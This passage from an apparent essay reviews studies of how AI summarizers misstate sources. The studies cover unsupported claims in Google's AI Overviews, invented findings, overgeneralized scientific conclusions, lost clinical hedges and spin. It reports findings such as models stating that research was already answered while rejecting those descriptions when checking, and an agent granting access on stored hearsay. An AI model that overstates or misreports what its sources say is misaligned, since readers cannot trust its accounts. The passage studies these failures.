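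A reader can also criticize a summary without settling these questions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes judging outputs by how they function. If a system with no access to tracking data produces "Your package arrives Tuesday", the claim is unjustified regardless of what happens inside the system. The overstated summary of the trial can be criticized on the same grounds.

TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a LessWrong essay, that people read to engage with the thinking that produced a text. They want to ask the writer questions, see how the writer's views develop and track how often the writer is right. They also want to trace claims back to the original testimony. Suppose David wants to ostracize Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both relied on Eve, David has only one source for both accusations. TsviBT describes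 model text as unsourced near-consensus, which makes such tracing impossible, and adds that even if models had minds, people who post model text would not be giving their own testimony.

Some commenters thought that this underrated the models. One said that models plainly have thought processes and that he would answer any special definition of "thought" by saying that planes do fly. Another pointed out that GPT-5 can lay out its work, correct itself and look things up. A third comment, more relevant to summaries, compared a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model had produced both, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone could check it, but the accounts would be worthless. A summary is like the number for readers who have the report open,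 because they can check it. For other readers it is closer to the veterans' accounts, although it may describe a real trial.

Another commenter observed that nearly the same objection applies to a person who hires a ghostwriter. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from people who present words they haven't examined as their own, whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Reading the model like a thermometer

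An instrument such as a thermometer does not vouch for its readings. Sanford Goldberg notes that when a computer produces false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) describes Ernest Sosa's account of when beliefs based on instruments are justified. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as past experience or other people's recommendation. If a summarizer is an instrument, a reader's warrant would rest on its record, and evidence that it often errs on the kind of document being summarized would defeat that warrant.

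That record bears only on what the Harrow Bay report says, so the reader still has to trust the researchers about the drug.

It is also unclear which error rate matters. Suppose a summarizer misstates 1% of the claims in news stories, which make up 90% of its work, and 11% of the claims in clinical trial reports, which make up the rest. Its overall rate is 2%. Sosa's condition concerns reliability in the situation, which favours the 11% figure when the summary is of a trial. But the rate may also vary with the length of the report, the wording of the request and whether the claim is a number or a hedge, so someone could always pick a narrower category. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

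There may be no good way to decide how narrowly to define the cases used to measure the reliability of a person's judgement. With a model, a tester can run the same request on the same report 1,000 times, and if 30 of the summaries drop the word "may", the error rate for that exact case is about 3%. A summarizer therefore has many reliabilities, which vary with the case, but an ordinary reader will seldom know the relevant one. The overall figure gives the reader some reason to trust a summary of a trial, but less if the reader has reason to think that trials are harder to summarize than news.

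Freiman's *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) objects that theories of instruments deal with signs, such as the height of a column of mercury, while chatbots produce sentences. Iizuka responds by classifying beliefs by how the reader treats the model's output. A reader who takes a sentence at face value is treating the model as a testifier, and one who interprets it in light of the model's known tendencies is treating it as an instrument. An instrument needs to be stable more than accurate, since someone who sets a clock ten minutes fast can read 1:55 and know that it is about 1:45. Iizuka notes that systems like ChatGPT sometimes reverse the meaning of complicated negations, skip sentences and replace technical terms with near-synonyms. Users who know these tendencies can correct for them, and because so many people use the same system, they can share what they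 learn.

Readers can correct for only some consistent errors. If a clock is ten minutes fast, its owner can subtract ten minutes, because the clock still shows a different reading for each time. A summarizer that always deletes "may" is just as consistent, but it writes the same sentence for a cautious finding as for a firm one. A reader who knows this can be suspicious of every finding but cannot tell which ones were hedged in the source.

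Readers might also catch errors by judgement. In a simple model of Iizuka's, an AI's statements are true with probability *a*, and a reader correctly tells true ones from false ones with probability *b*. The reader believes whatever seems true and ignores the rest. The chance that a resulting belief is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the reader judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims the reader accepts will be true. If the reader's judgement is no better than a coin toss, that falls to 60%, the AI's own accuracy. Someone who hasn't seen the Harrow Bay report probably can't judge the overstated summary much better than that, since nothing in "the drug speeds recovery" reveals the error. Iizuka admits that nobody yet knows how well people filter what chatbots produce, and suspects that unconsciously treating chatbots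 as human makes filtering harder.

Even a very reliable instrument may not convey the reasons for what it reports. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes being right through a reliable process from having reflective justification, which means having access to the reasons for a belief. An engineer can rely on the Pythagorean theorem because it is in a textbook, but someone who has followed a proof also knows why it holds. Hila argues that language models can reliably transmit information that people justified earlier, but cannot supply reflective justification because they have no access to the reasons behind that information. Their tendency to make things up also limits their reliability. Hila's larger worry is that people who get correct results this way will stop trying to understand them.

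A summary can pass on reasons that the model doesn't understand. The faithful summary mentions that the trial was unblinded and gives the two medians, so a reader who knows why blinding matters can see why the researchers wrote "may". The same reader couldn't work this out from the overstated summary, which omits these details.

### Delivering someone else's words

When Freiman's smartphone reads out a text message from his brother, Freiman considers it his brother's testimony. If a summary works in the same way, the researchers remain the testifiers and the reader's warrant comes from them. This fits the first-link principle, which requires a knower only at the start of the chain. Anything that discredits the researchers would defeat the warrant, and so would a sign that the message changed on the way. The reader also needs some assurance that the channel is working, which the summarizer's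 record can provide. A reader can therefore treat the model as an instrument for finding out what the report contains, and as a channel when deciding whose testimony about the drug to accept.

The argument that a model's words mean nothing also matters less on the channel view. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita, who overhears that a bat is stuck in the window but doesn't know which sort of bat the speaker meant. When she later reports that someone said a bat was stuck there, what she has reported depends on the first speaker's intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models can get meaning by deferring to others in this way, but a reader can defer to the source. If the Harrow Bay researchers defined recovery as two days without a fever, the reader can take "recovery" in the summary to mean whatever the researchers meant by it.

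A phone reads out every word of a message, while a summarizer drops most of a report and rewrites the rest. At some point the result is no longer the author's. Whether the author would have to stand by the result is a better test of this than how many words changed, because deleting just the word "may" produces a new claim, whereas a good translation keeps the claim despite changing every word. The Harrow Bay researchers could hardly disown the faithful summary, but they could fairly say they never wrote what the overstated one attributes to them.

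Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose the report also said that patients over 70 recovered no faster with the drug, and a summary left this out. The researchers would have to stand by each sentence in the summary, but they could still object that it misrepresents their findings. So the test has to apply to the whole summary as well as to each sentence.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that models preserve the general patterns of a practice such as testimony more consistently than they preserve who said something, its exact wording, where it came from or what counts against it. Those are the things a channel most needs to keep. But the prediction concerns what models retain from training, and they may do better with a document they have just received.

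### Whom the reader can refer a challenge to

On Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something entitles others to repeat it and to refer any challenge back to the speaker, who then has to defend the claim. Benjamin McMyler treats this right to refer challenges back as part of what distinguishes testimony from other evidence. He thinks hearers don't have it when the speaker is insincere, because such a speaker hasn't taken on the responsibility of defending the claim. A review of his book *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether that is plausible. A liar may be unable to meet a challenge and still have an obligation to meet it. A model is in roughly the opposite position, since it may well produce a good answer but has no obligation to anyone.

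Suppose the reader of the drug-trial summary tells a friend about the result, and the friend objects that patients who know they are taking a new drug may just feel better. With the faithful summary, the reader can refer the friend to the researchers, who made the claim, have the patients' records, and wrote "may" partly because of this objection. With the overstated one, the researchers can reply that they never said the drug speeds recovery in general. With the miscredited one, the reader would send the friend to the medicines regulator, which had nothing to do with the trial.

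The friend might instead doubt that the researchers wrote any such thing. Checking the report would settle that. If the reader doesn't have the report, the model's developer can at most vouch for how its product performs in general, since nobody at the company wrote the summary or has necessarily read the report. Freiman also points to the problem Helen Nissenbaum calls "many hands," in which it may be hard to say who is to blame for an outcome because many people contributed to it. Freiman leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them.

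Readers often get a summary from another person. A doctor who copies one into a letter to a patient makes its claims herself, and the patient can ask her to defend them. If she labels it as a chatbot's summary that she hasn't checked, she vouches for little beyond where it came from. If she has compared it with the original report, she can answer for its accuracy, which may help the patient more than any general statistic about the model.

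Many people request a summary themselves, so nobody has vouched for it, and there may be nobody to ask about some of its claims. Neither the researchers nor the developer said that the drug has been on sale since 2011 or that it could save employers £200 per patient. The reader can question the model, and its output may identify the relevant passage or correctly state that there isn't one. This helps if the reader then checks the passage, but the model could also generate a justification as groundless as the original claim. A reader who has already repeated the claim to the friend as a fact is the one who has to defend it.

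## How often summaries say what their sources do not

A reader who cannot question anyone about a summary can still consider the summarizer's record. The simplest measure is how often its summaries make claims their sources don't support. Published rates range from a few percent to 90%. Differences in model quality account for part of that range, but much of it depends on what the researchers chose to count.

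### Splitting, comparing and labelling

Researchers usually split a summary into single claims, compare each claim with the source and label it. People then check a sample of the labels. Language models now do most of the splitting and labelling, because checking tens of thousands of claims by hand would take too long. Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, for both steps in their study of Google's AI Overviews.

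One overview in their data was about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players. It gave the dates, the place, the times of the rounds and the channels. Grok turned this into 13 claims, such as "The 2026 NFL Draft will be broadcast on ABC." The overview listed four broadcasters, but the claims included all of them except ESPN.

Grok's most common mistake was missing facts. Two annotators checked 100 overviews and the 1,379 claims Grok had extracted from them, and found that it had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Only 24 of the extracted claims were faulty, half of them because they made no sense on their own, and none misstated the overview. Grok was also instructed to skip opinions, advice and recommendations, so if an overview recommended a cold bath for a fever, nobody would have checked whether the cited pages did too.

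Grok then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited and chose one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only loosely or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
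| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

One overview's claim that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon was labeled Incorrect because, according to a page it cited, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview's claim that Coachella festival tickets were available on a site called AXS was labeled Omitted because none of its sources mentioned AXS. A claim counted as supported if any of the cited pages backed it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page.

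Xu and colleagues count Ambiguous, Incorrect and Omitted claims as unsupported, which gives their headline rate of 11.0%. Counting only contradictions would lower the rate to 2.7%. Adding Vague claims to the original three categories would raise it to 15.4%, and there is a case for doing so. One claim labelled Vague was that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. This was a reasonable estimate, but it did not appear in the overview's sources. The cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and mentioned that the show tends to run for three and a half hours.

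The checker's own mistakes also move the result. Suppose that a fraction *r* of claims is really unsupported, and that the checker wrongly passes a fraction *m* of those and wrongly fails a fraction *f* of the supported ones. The measured rate is then

*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*.

If *r* is 2%, *m* is 10% and *f* is 5%, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged claims are false alarms. A checker of fixed quality therefore becomes less useful for measuring summarizers as they improve.

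False alarms don't seem to have been a big problem for Xu and colleagues. Their annotators re-labelled 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with Grok on 98, including all 60 it had labelled as failures. The other two were among the 40 claims Grok had passed, one labelled Clear and one Vague, and Grok had been too lenient on both. If 5% of all the claims it passed were really unsupported, the true failure rate would be about 15.5% instead of 11.0%. It may be lower than 15.5%, because a claim that moves from Clear to Vague still doesn't count as a failure.

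Twenty checks per label is not many, though, since a label that was wrong one time in eight would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twenty. The annotators also worked from the pages that Grok had matched to each claim, so they might have missed a supporting passage that Grok had also missed.

### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, which lists currently popular searches. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they sent 55,393 of them to Google from a server in Virginia, and 7,583 returned an AI Overview. They could check 7,491 of those overviews, which contained 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% appeared on none of the pages the researchers could read.

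Some of the Omitted claims may well be true, like the sentence about 2011 in the padded Harrow Bay summary. For instance, Coachella may sell tickets through AXS. The Incorrect claims are more worrying because the overview cites a page that contradicts them.

Some of the 11.0% is probably due to pages the researchers did not collect. They left out YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which are hard to gather automatically and make up about 14% of the links. A claim that came from a video would therefore be counted as unsupported. Of the 9,449 Incorrect and Omitted claims, 5,658 were in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of these, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%.

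That assumption is too generous. If a claim in an overview contradicts a cited news article but agrees with a video, it would move from Incorrect to Ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported. If the missing pages could support only Omitted claims, the rate would fall to about 6.7%.

Live information causes a smaller distortion. In the climate category, where most queries were about the weather, only 48.2% of claims had support. Google takes current temperatures from a data feed, and the numbers on the cited page had changed by the time the researchers collected it, often hours or days later. But climate accounts for less than 2% of the overviews, so leaving it out would lower the overall rate of unsupported claims by less than a point. After similar corrections for information such as school closures, between 85.9% and 94.8% of claims had support in each of the other 18 topics. Health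 had the highest rate, but it contributed only 74 overviews.

Readers mostly can't spot the bad overviews by looking at the sites they cite. Xu and colleagues compared the share of supported claims with a credibility score for the cited websites, on which Reuters gets 1 and Facebook about 0.4. The correlation was about 0.045, which means source quality accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in the share of supported claims. The scores covered only 60% of the links and rate whole websites instead of single pages, so a finer measure might show a stronger relationship. Still, the result fits the reductionist's point that good reasons to trust a journal do not carry over to whatever summarized it, since a model can summarize an excellent article as inaccurately as a poor one.

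It is hard to tell how far the 11.0% applies to ordinary searches. It comes from trending queries, which are mostly about that day's events, and more than half of the overviews were about sports and entertainment. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google produced overviews for only 8.1% of trending queries, but for 51.5% of a sample meant to represent what people really search for and 94.6% of complicated questions taken from a Reddit forum. The study examined which sources Google picks and did not check whether the overviews reported them correctly. The best measurement of support therefore comes from a kind of search that seldom produces an overview. Explanations of how something works may be wrong more often than kick-off times, or less often, since the facts in them don't change by the hour.

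### From claims to whole summaries

People usually read an overview whole, so they may want to know how likely it is that everything in it has support. Each checked overview had about 13 claims. If every claim had an 89% chance of being supported, and the errors were independent of one another, the chance that all 13 were supported would be

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22.

In fact Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, nearly twice as many.

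When errors cluster, fewer overviews contain any. In an extreme case, 11% of overviews would be wrong in every claim and the other 89% would have no errors, with the same overall error rate. Real overviews fall somewhere between that extreme and fully independent errors. An overview about tomorrow's weather may have a dozen outdated figures. One that confuses two people with the same name will get the age, career and spouse wrong together. And if an overview took most of its material from a video the researchers hadn't collected, many of its claims would have looked unsupported. Overviews with at least one unsupported claim had about 2.5 on average, compared with the roughly 1.8 expected if unsupported claims occurred independently. In 64 overviews, no claim had support.

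Clustering is only part of the explanation, because the overviews also varied in length, and short ones are more likely to be fully supported. If half of them had 6 claims and the other half 20, the average would still be 13, but independent errors would leave about 30% fully supported instead of 22%.

The 41.9% is also likely to be somewhat high. Grok missed nearly three facts per overview, so an overview could have passed even if one of the missed facts was unsupported. If the missed facts failed as often as the others, and independently of them, the share of fully supported overviews would be closer to 30%. But errors cluster, so the missed facts in an otherwise clean overview are probably more likely than average to be supported, and the true share should lie between 30% and 41.9%.

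These numbers make more concrete the question of how often a relay may fail before its successes count as luck. Someone who requires a confidence of 0.9 for knowledge, and who knows only the overall rate, would fall just short for a single claim, even if the cited pages were never wrong. They would reach 0.9 for a health claim but fall far short for a whole overview, and a reader cannot easily tell whether an overview contains errors.

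Readers also cannot rely on someone else having checked an overview, because a search on a later day will almost certainly not show the same text. Xu and colleagues often ran the same query again on a later day. When both searches produced an overview, the wording was identical in 0.06% of cases, and on average only about 16% of the pages cited in either overview appeared in both.

### Condensing a document that the user supplies

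Much of this trouble disappears when a model summarizes a single document. The model doesn't have to choose between pages or reconcile them, and the checker has exactly the text that the model had, so a claim labelled Omitted really is absent from the source. Measurements of this simpler task should be more reliable, and the results should be better.

The best-known ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from business documents. It has each model summarize a set of articles and reports the share of summaries that a detector flags as inconsistent with their articles. A summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with five. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. In late 2025 it introduced a more difficult set to challenge the strongest models. Scores on the old and new sets can't be compared,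 since a model that seems to have got worse may only have been given harder articles.

Any such ranking depends on the accuracy of its detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by people who had worked at Vectara, introduced a different judge called FaithJudge. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and having a model write from them.) FaithJudge is a language model that gets the article, the new summary, and earlier summaries of the same article by other models, in which people have marked the invented parts. Models may make particular mistakes on an article, such as confusing two companies with similar names, and the marked summaries help the judge detect them. FaithJudge agreed with human judgements noticeably more often than earlier automatic methods did. But people have to label examples for every article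 first, so the method suits a fixed test better than summaries of new articles.

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, from Google's researchers, tests something close to summarizing. It gives models a document and a request, and other models judge the long answers. An answer passes only if the document supports all of it. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the leading models, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

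The pattern across models may last longer than the scores themselves. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall and beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at recalling facts from training and at answering questions with a search engine. But it scored 69.0% on staying within a supplied document, about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro and well outside the margin of error. Similarly, o3 was slightly ahead of GPT-5 at recalling facts but far behind it on documents. A model that has learned more facts has more to add, and in this test an addition counts as a failure even if it's true. Maynez and colleagues made the same point about much older systems, noting that training can reward a model for departing from its source.

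Answers based on supplied documents are plausibly better supported than AI Overviews, since the task is easier, but the size of the difference is a guess. About 70% of the answers passed, while 41.9% of AI Overviews were fully supported. If the answers had 13 claims each, with independent errors, a 70% pass rate would correspond to an error rate of about 2.7% per claim, a quarter of the rate for overviews. With clustered errors it would be higher. But nobody has shown that the answers were that long, and the two studies used different judges, questions and standards for what counts as an answer.

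Even a summary of a single document can contain an invented finding. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize one of his own papers, and Claude reported that the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, explains that the paper describes poetry workshops about environmental change, held with two community groups, and does not examine memory. The summary also got the year wrong. If the model had only the title to work from, this case resembles the truncated Harrow Bay report, except that here the model guessed wrong. Illingworth thinks that models have improved a great deal since then, and that the usual problem now is exaggeration of a real finding. This is one person's experience, but he knew the paper well enough to recognize the error without checking.

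### Legal tools, medical answers and research agents

Errors matter more in law and medicine, and tests in both fields produced poor results, though the systems tested are now at least a generation old. *Hallucination-free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) examined commercial tools that answer legal questions from databases of cases and statutes. Between 17% and 33% of the time, the tools gave a false answer or cited a source that didn't support their answer. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

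In reviewing earlier work, Xu and colleagues report the medical result of 50% to 90% as a share of statements, but Wu and colleagues were counting whole responses. Read as a share of statements, that range makes Xu and colleagues' own 11.0% look like an enormous improvement. It is fairer to compare 11.0% with about 30%, both of which are shares of individual statements, or to compare the 58% of overviews that had at least one unsupported claim with the 50% to 90% of medical responses. By the second comparison, AI Overviews are not obviously better, though they were answering different questions.

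*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2025) audited ordinary AI search engines and some research agents, which search for several minutes, read more, and then write a long report. It split each answer into statements and checked whether each listed source supported each statement. The agents were less overconfident than the search engines and cited sources more thoroughly, but large shares of their statements had no support in any source they listed. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The agents tested were from 2025, and current ones may be a good deal better.

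The longer a report is, the more likely it is to contain an unsupported claim. A report with 100 claims and an error rate of 2%, far below anything measured for AI Overviews, has about a 13% chance of being fully supported if errors are independent. The chance is higher if errors cluster, but it's still unreasonable to expect a long report to have no unsupported claims. Readers would do better to check the claims they intend to use.

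### How often people misreport their sources

Mixing up statements and responses is a common human error, and medical researchers have counted similar errors for decades. They call it a quotation error when an article cites a reference for a statement that the reference does not support, whether or not the article quotes it word for word. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, including 11.9% with major errors. A larger analysis by the same researchers, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It found an error rate of 16.9%, with about half of the errors major, and no significant improvement over the years.

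Medical journal articles, despite editing and peer review, seem to misreport sources about as often as Google's summaries do. If an 11% error rate prevents a text from passing on knowledge from its sources, then much of what doctors learned from review articles wasn't knowledge either. Non-reductionists might therefore worry less about summarizers, though a reductionist could just as reasonably worry more about review articles.

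The comparison is weak in several ways. A medical article usually cites a source for a difficult technical claim, while a typical AI Overview in the sample covered simpler material, such as a television schedule. The 5.2% rate of unsupported health claims is a closer match, but it comes from few overviews, and those answered popular searches rather than clinical questions. Xu and colleagues also tried to check every factual claim in an overview, while only some of the claims in a journal article have citations to check. But their method was more forgiving in one respect, because a claim could pass if any of the cited pages, typically eight, supported it, while a medical quotation has to match the specific reference given for it.

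Citing a paper also differs from summarizing it. Authors cite a finding to support their own argument, which gives them a motive to distort it that a summarizer doesn't have. A fair test would give people and models the same documents, ask both for summaries, and have checkers label the claims without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

The two counts also differ in how they handle exaggeration. Many of the quotation errors that medical checkers class as minor oversimplify a finding or extend it too far, so that the source supports only a weaker version. Grok's labels had no category for these errors. A claim that dropped the "may" from a cautious finding could have been labeled Vague, or even Clear, and counted as supported.

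## How summaries change the strength and scope of claims

A source gives readers grounds only for claims no stronger than its own. The Harrow Bay trial is evidence that the drug helps adults with mild illness, but much weaker evidence that it helps everyone. Suppose a reader of the report is 90% confident that the drug helps these adults. If it does, they think there is a 50% chance that it also helps children, and if it helps both, a 60% chance that it works in severe illness too. Their confidence in the general claim should be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. A summary that leaves out "adults with mild illness" encourages readers to be 90% confident in the general claim, when only 27% is warranted.

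### From "may help" to "helps"

A summary can change more than the scope of a claim. The table shows four changes, using the Harrow Bay report with two more invented findings added, one about missed doses and one about sleep.

| Change | Report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | The drug may shorten recovery | The drug shortens recovery |
| Past finding made general | Patients on the drug recovered in a median of 5 days | People on the drug recover in 5 days |
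| Correlation made causal | Patients who took every dose recovered sooner | Taking every dose speeds recovery |
| Lost basis | Patients told nurses that they slept better | Patients slept better |

Dropping "may" hides the researchers' doubt. Changing the tense turns a fact about patients in one trial into a prediction about anyone who takes the drug. In the third row, some patients may have been too ill to swallow tablets, which would explain both the missed doses and the slow recovery. In the fourth, nobody at the hospital measured sleep, but a reader of the summary would probably assume somebody had.

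Many languages have grammar that helps prevent this last change. Kwon notes in *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) that speakers of these languages must mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. In English, speakers can do this with words such as "reportedly", but these are optional and easy to cut.

Models can also present correlations as causes. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), researchers asked three models to write press-release headlines about spurious correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely to present the correlation as causal. The models, especially GPT-4o Mini, were more likely to do so when the request itself treated the link as causal.

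### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The largest study of scope is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). It collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, of which 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from broader journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

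Two experts coded the originals and the summaries by the same criteria. They classed a text's conclusion as "generalized" if the text reported a result in the present tense, recommended an action, or used a generic (a statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "children like sweets"). Otherwise they classed it as "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, coded 100 texts and mostly agreed with the two experts.

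Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. The models' summaries of those abstracts had more, with one exception.

| Model | Generalized, plain request | Generalized, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
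| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The broader science journals left the models little room to overgeneralize, because 88 of their 100 abstracts had generalized conclusions already.

Some published comparisons sound more dramatic than these percentages because they use odds ratios. Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalize, but 39 is the ratio of the odds. The share that generalized rose from 20% to 89%, which is about four and a half times as many. Their comparison with human writers, which used expert summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, also reports odds. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones, which did not differ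 significantly from the articles. This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the human writers were specialists writing for other specialists. Less specialized writers, such as university press officers, might have done worse.

When the request told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion roughly doubled, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this may resemble how people think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test the idea. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%, but most chatbot users cannot change this setting.

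Newer models generally did worse. The share rose from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, from Claude 2 to 3.5 to 3.7, and from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to ChatGPT-4o, before falling with ChatGPT-4.5. One possible cause is training on human ratings, if raters prefer confident answers that seem to apply to everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That advice looks weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalized in only one fewer case than ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralize. Neither result meets the paper's stricter significance threshold for this comparison.

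The coders did not judge whether a generalization was justified, and many of the generalized claims still contained hedges, so the 89% figure for LLaMA 3.3 does not mean that 89% of its summaries were misleading. For example, one abstract found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would find misleading. But the coding also missed some serious changes. Another abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o's summary said that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. The coders recorded the change of tense but not the more important change from correlation to cause.

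Generics may matter because readers interpret them differently from one another. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people research conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", along with past-tense and hedged versions. Laypeople rated the generic versions as more broadly applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest. So when a scientist writes a generic but means "in many patients", a summary that copies the sentence exactly can still mislead a lay reader.

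All ten models in the 2025 study are now out of date. The nearest evidence on current models comes from a different task, telling a researcher whether anyone has already studied a question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) used questions from newly accepted papers, which earlier work should not have answered. In 43 cases a model described an earlier paper as answering the question or coming very close, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. Newer models evidently still overstate what papers establish, even when they can detect the overstatement.

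Zyskind also shows that adding hedges can mislead, so a cautiously worded summary may still fail to match its evidence. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the new questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers based on the same papers, it stated this plainly only 8% of the time and usually described earlier work as having mostly answered the question. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their yes-or-no judgements and their ordinary answers.

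### Lost hedges and hearsay

In medical notes, "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan and "pneumonia" to immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, used software to find 9,184 places in 1,200 clinical documents where a word or phrase marked how certain a doctor was. They had three models summarize the documents for another clinician. When a summary kept the medical finding, it kept the original level of certainty only 43% to 46% of the time. In about 40% of cases, the summary dropped the marker and presented the finding as definite. Summaries presented a finding as less certain only about 2% of the time.

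About a third of the markers were negations such as "no evidence of", so these figures do not measure only lost hedges. Reviewers judged 82% of the software's sampled extractions correct. The three models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small, fast models from 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

An instruction to preserve hedged statements and not turn them into definite claims raised the rate to between 56% and 63%. This seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy backfired. The clinical instruction may have worked better because it described the exact mistake to avoid, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not specify what to keep. The models and measures also differed, so this is only a guess.

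A summary can also lose the fact that a claim was hearsay. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives the example of an AI agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores a note that Alice became an administrator on a particular date. Later the agent reads the note and gives Alice access she should not have. Kwon built a tool to catch such changes, and it flagged five of eight pieces of hedged hearsay stored by mem0, a memory system for AI agents. The sample is tiny, and in Kwon's larger hand-labelled collection, 27 of the 29 bad notes were bad because they added something, not because they lost a hedge.

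Kwon's tool also shows why this kind of loss is difficult to count. English has a fairly small set of words for "not", and a word list found 94% of the negations in text it had not been tuned on. People can express doubt or credit a source in many more ways, and word lists found only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Using a model as the checker doesn't fully solve the problem. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on turning research papers into policy briefs, reports that leading models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported because they missed the paper's qualifiers.

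### When the source itself overstates

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results allow. In one breast cancer trial, two treatments differed in the time before the disease progressed, but chance could easily have produced a difference of that size. The abstract nevertheless concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it. A neutral abstract would state that treatment A was not more effective.

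Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models 30 cancer-trial abstracts with spin and 30 matching versions with the spin removed. The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 0.7 for human experts in an earlier study. The models then wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts, and three models rated the summaries. Summaries of the abstracts with spin scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than summaries of the versions without it, depending on which model rated them.

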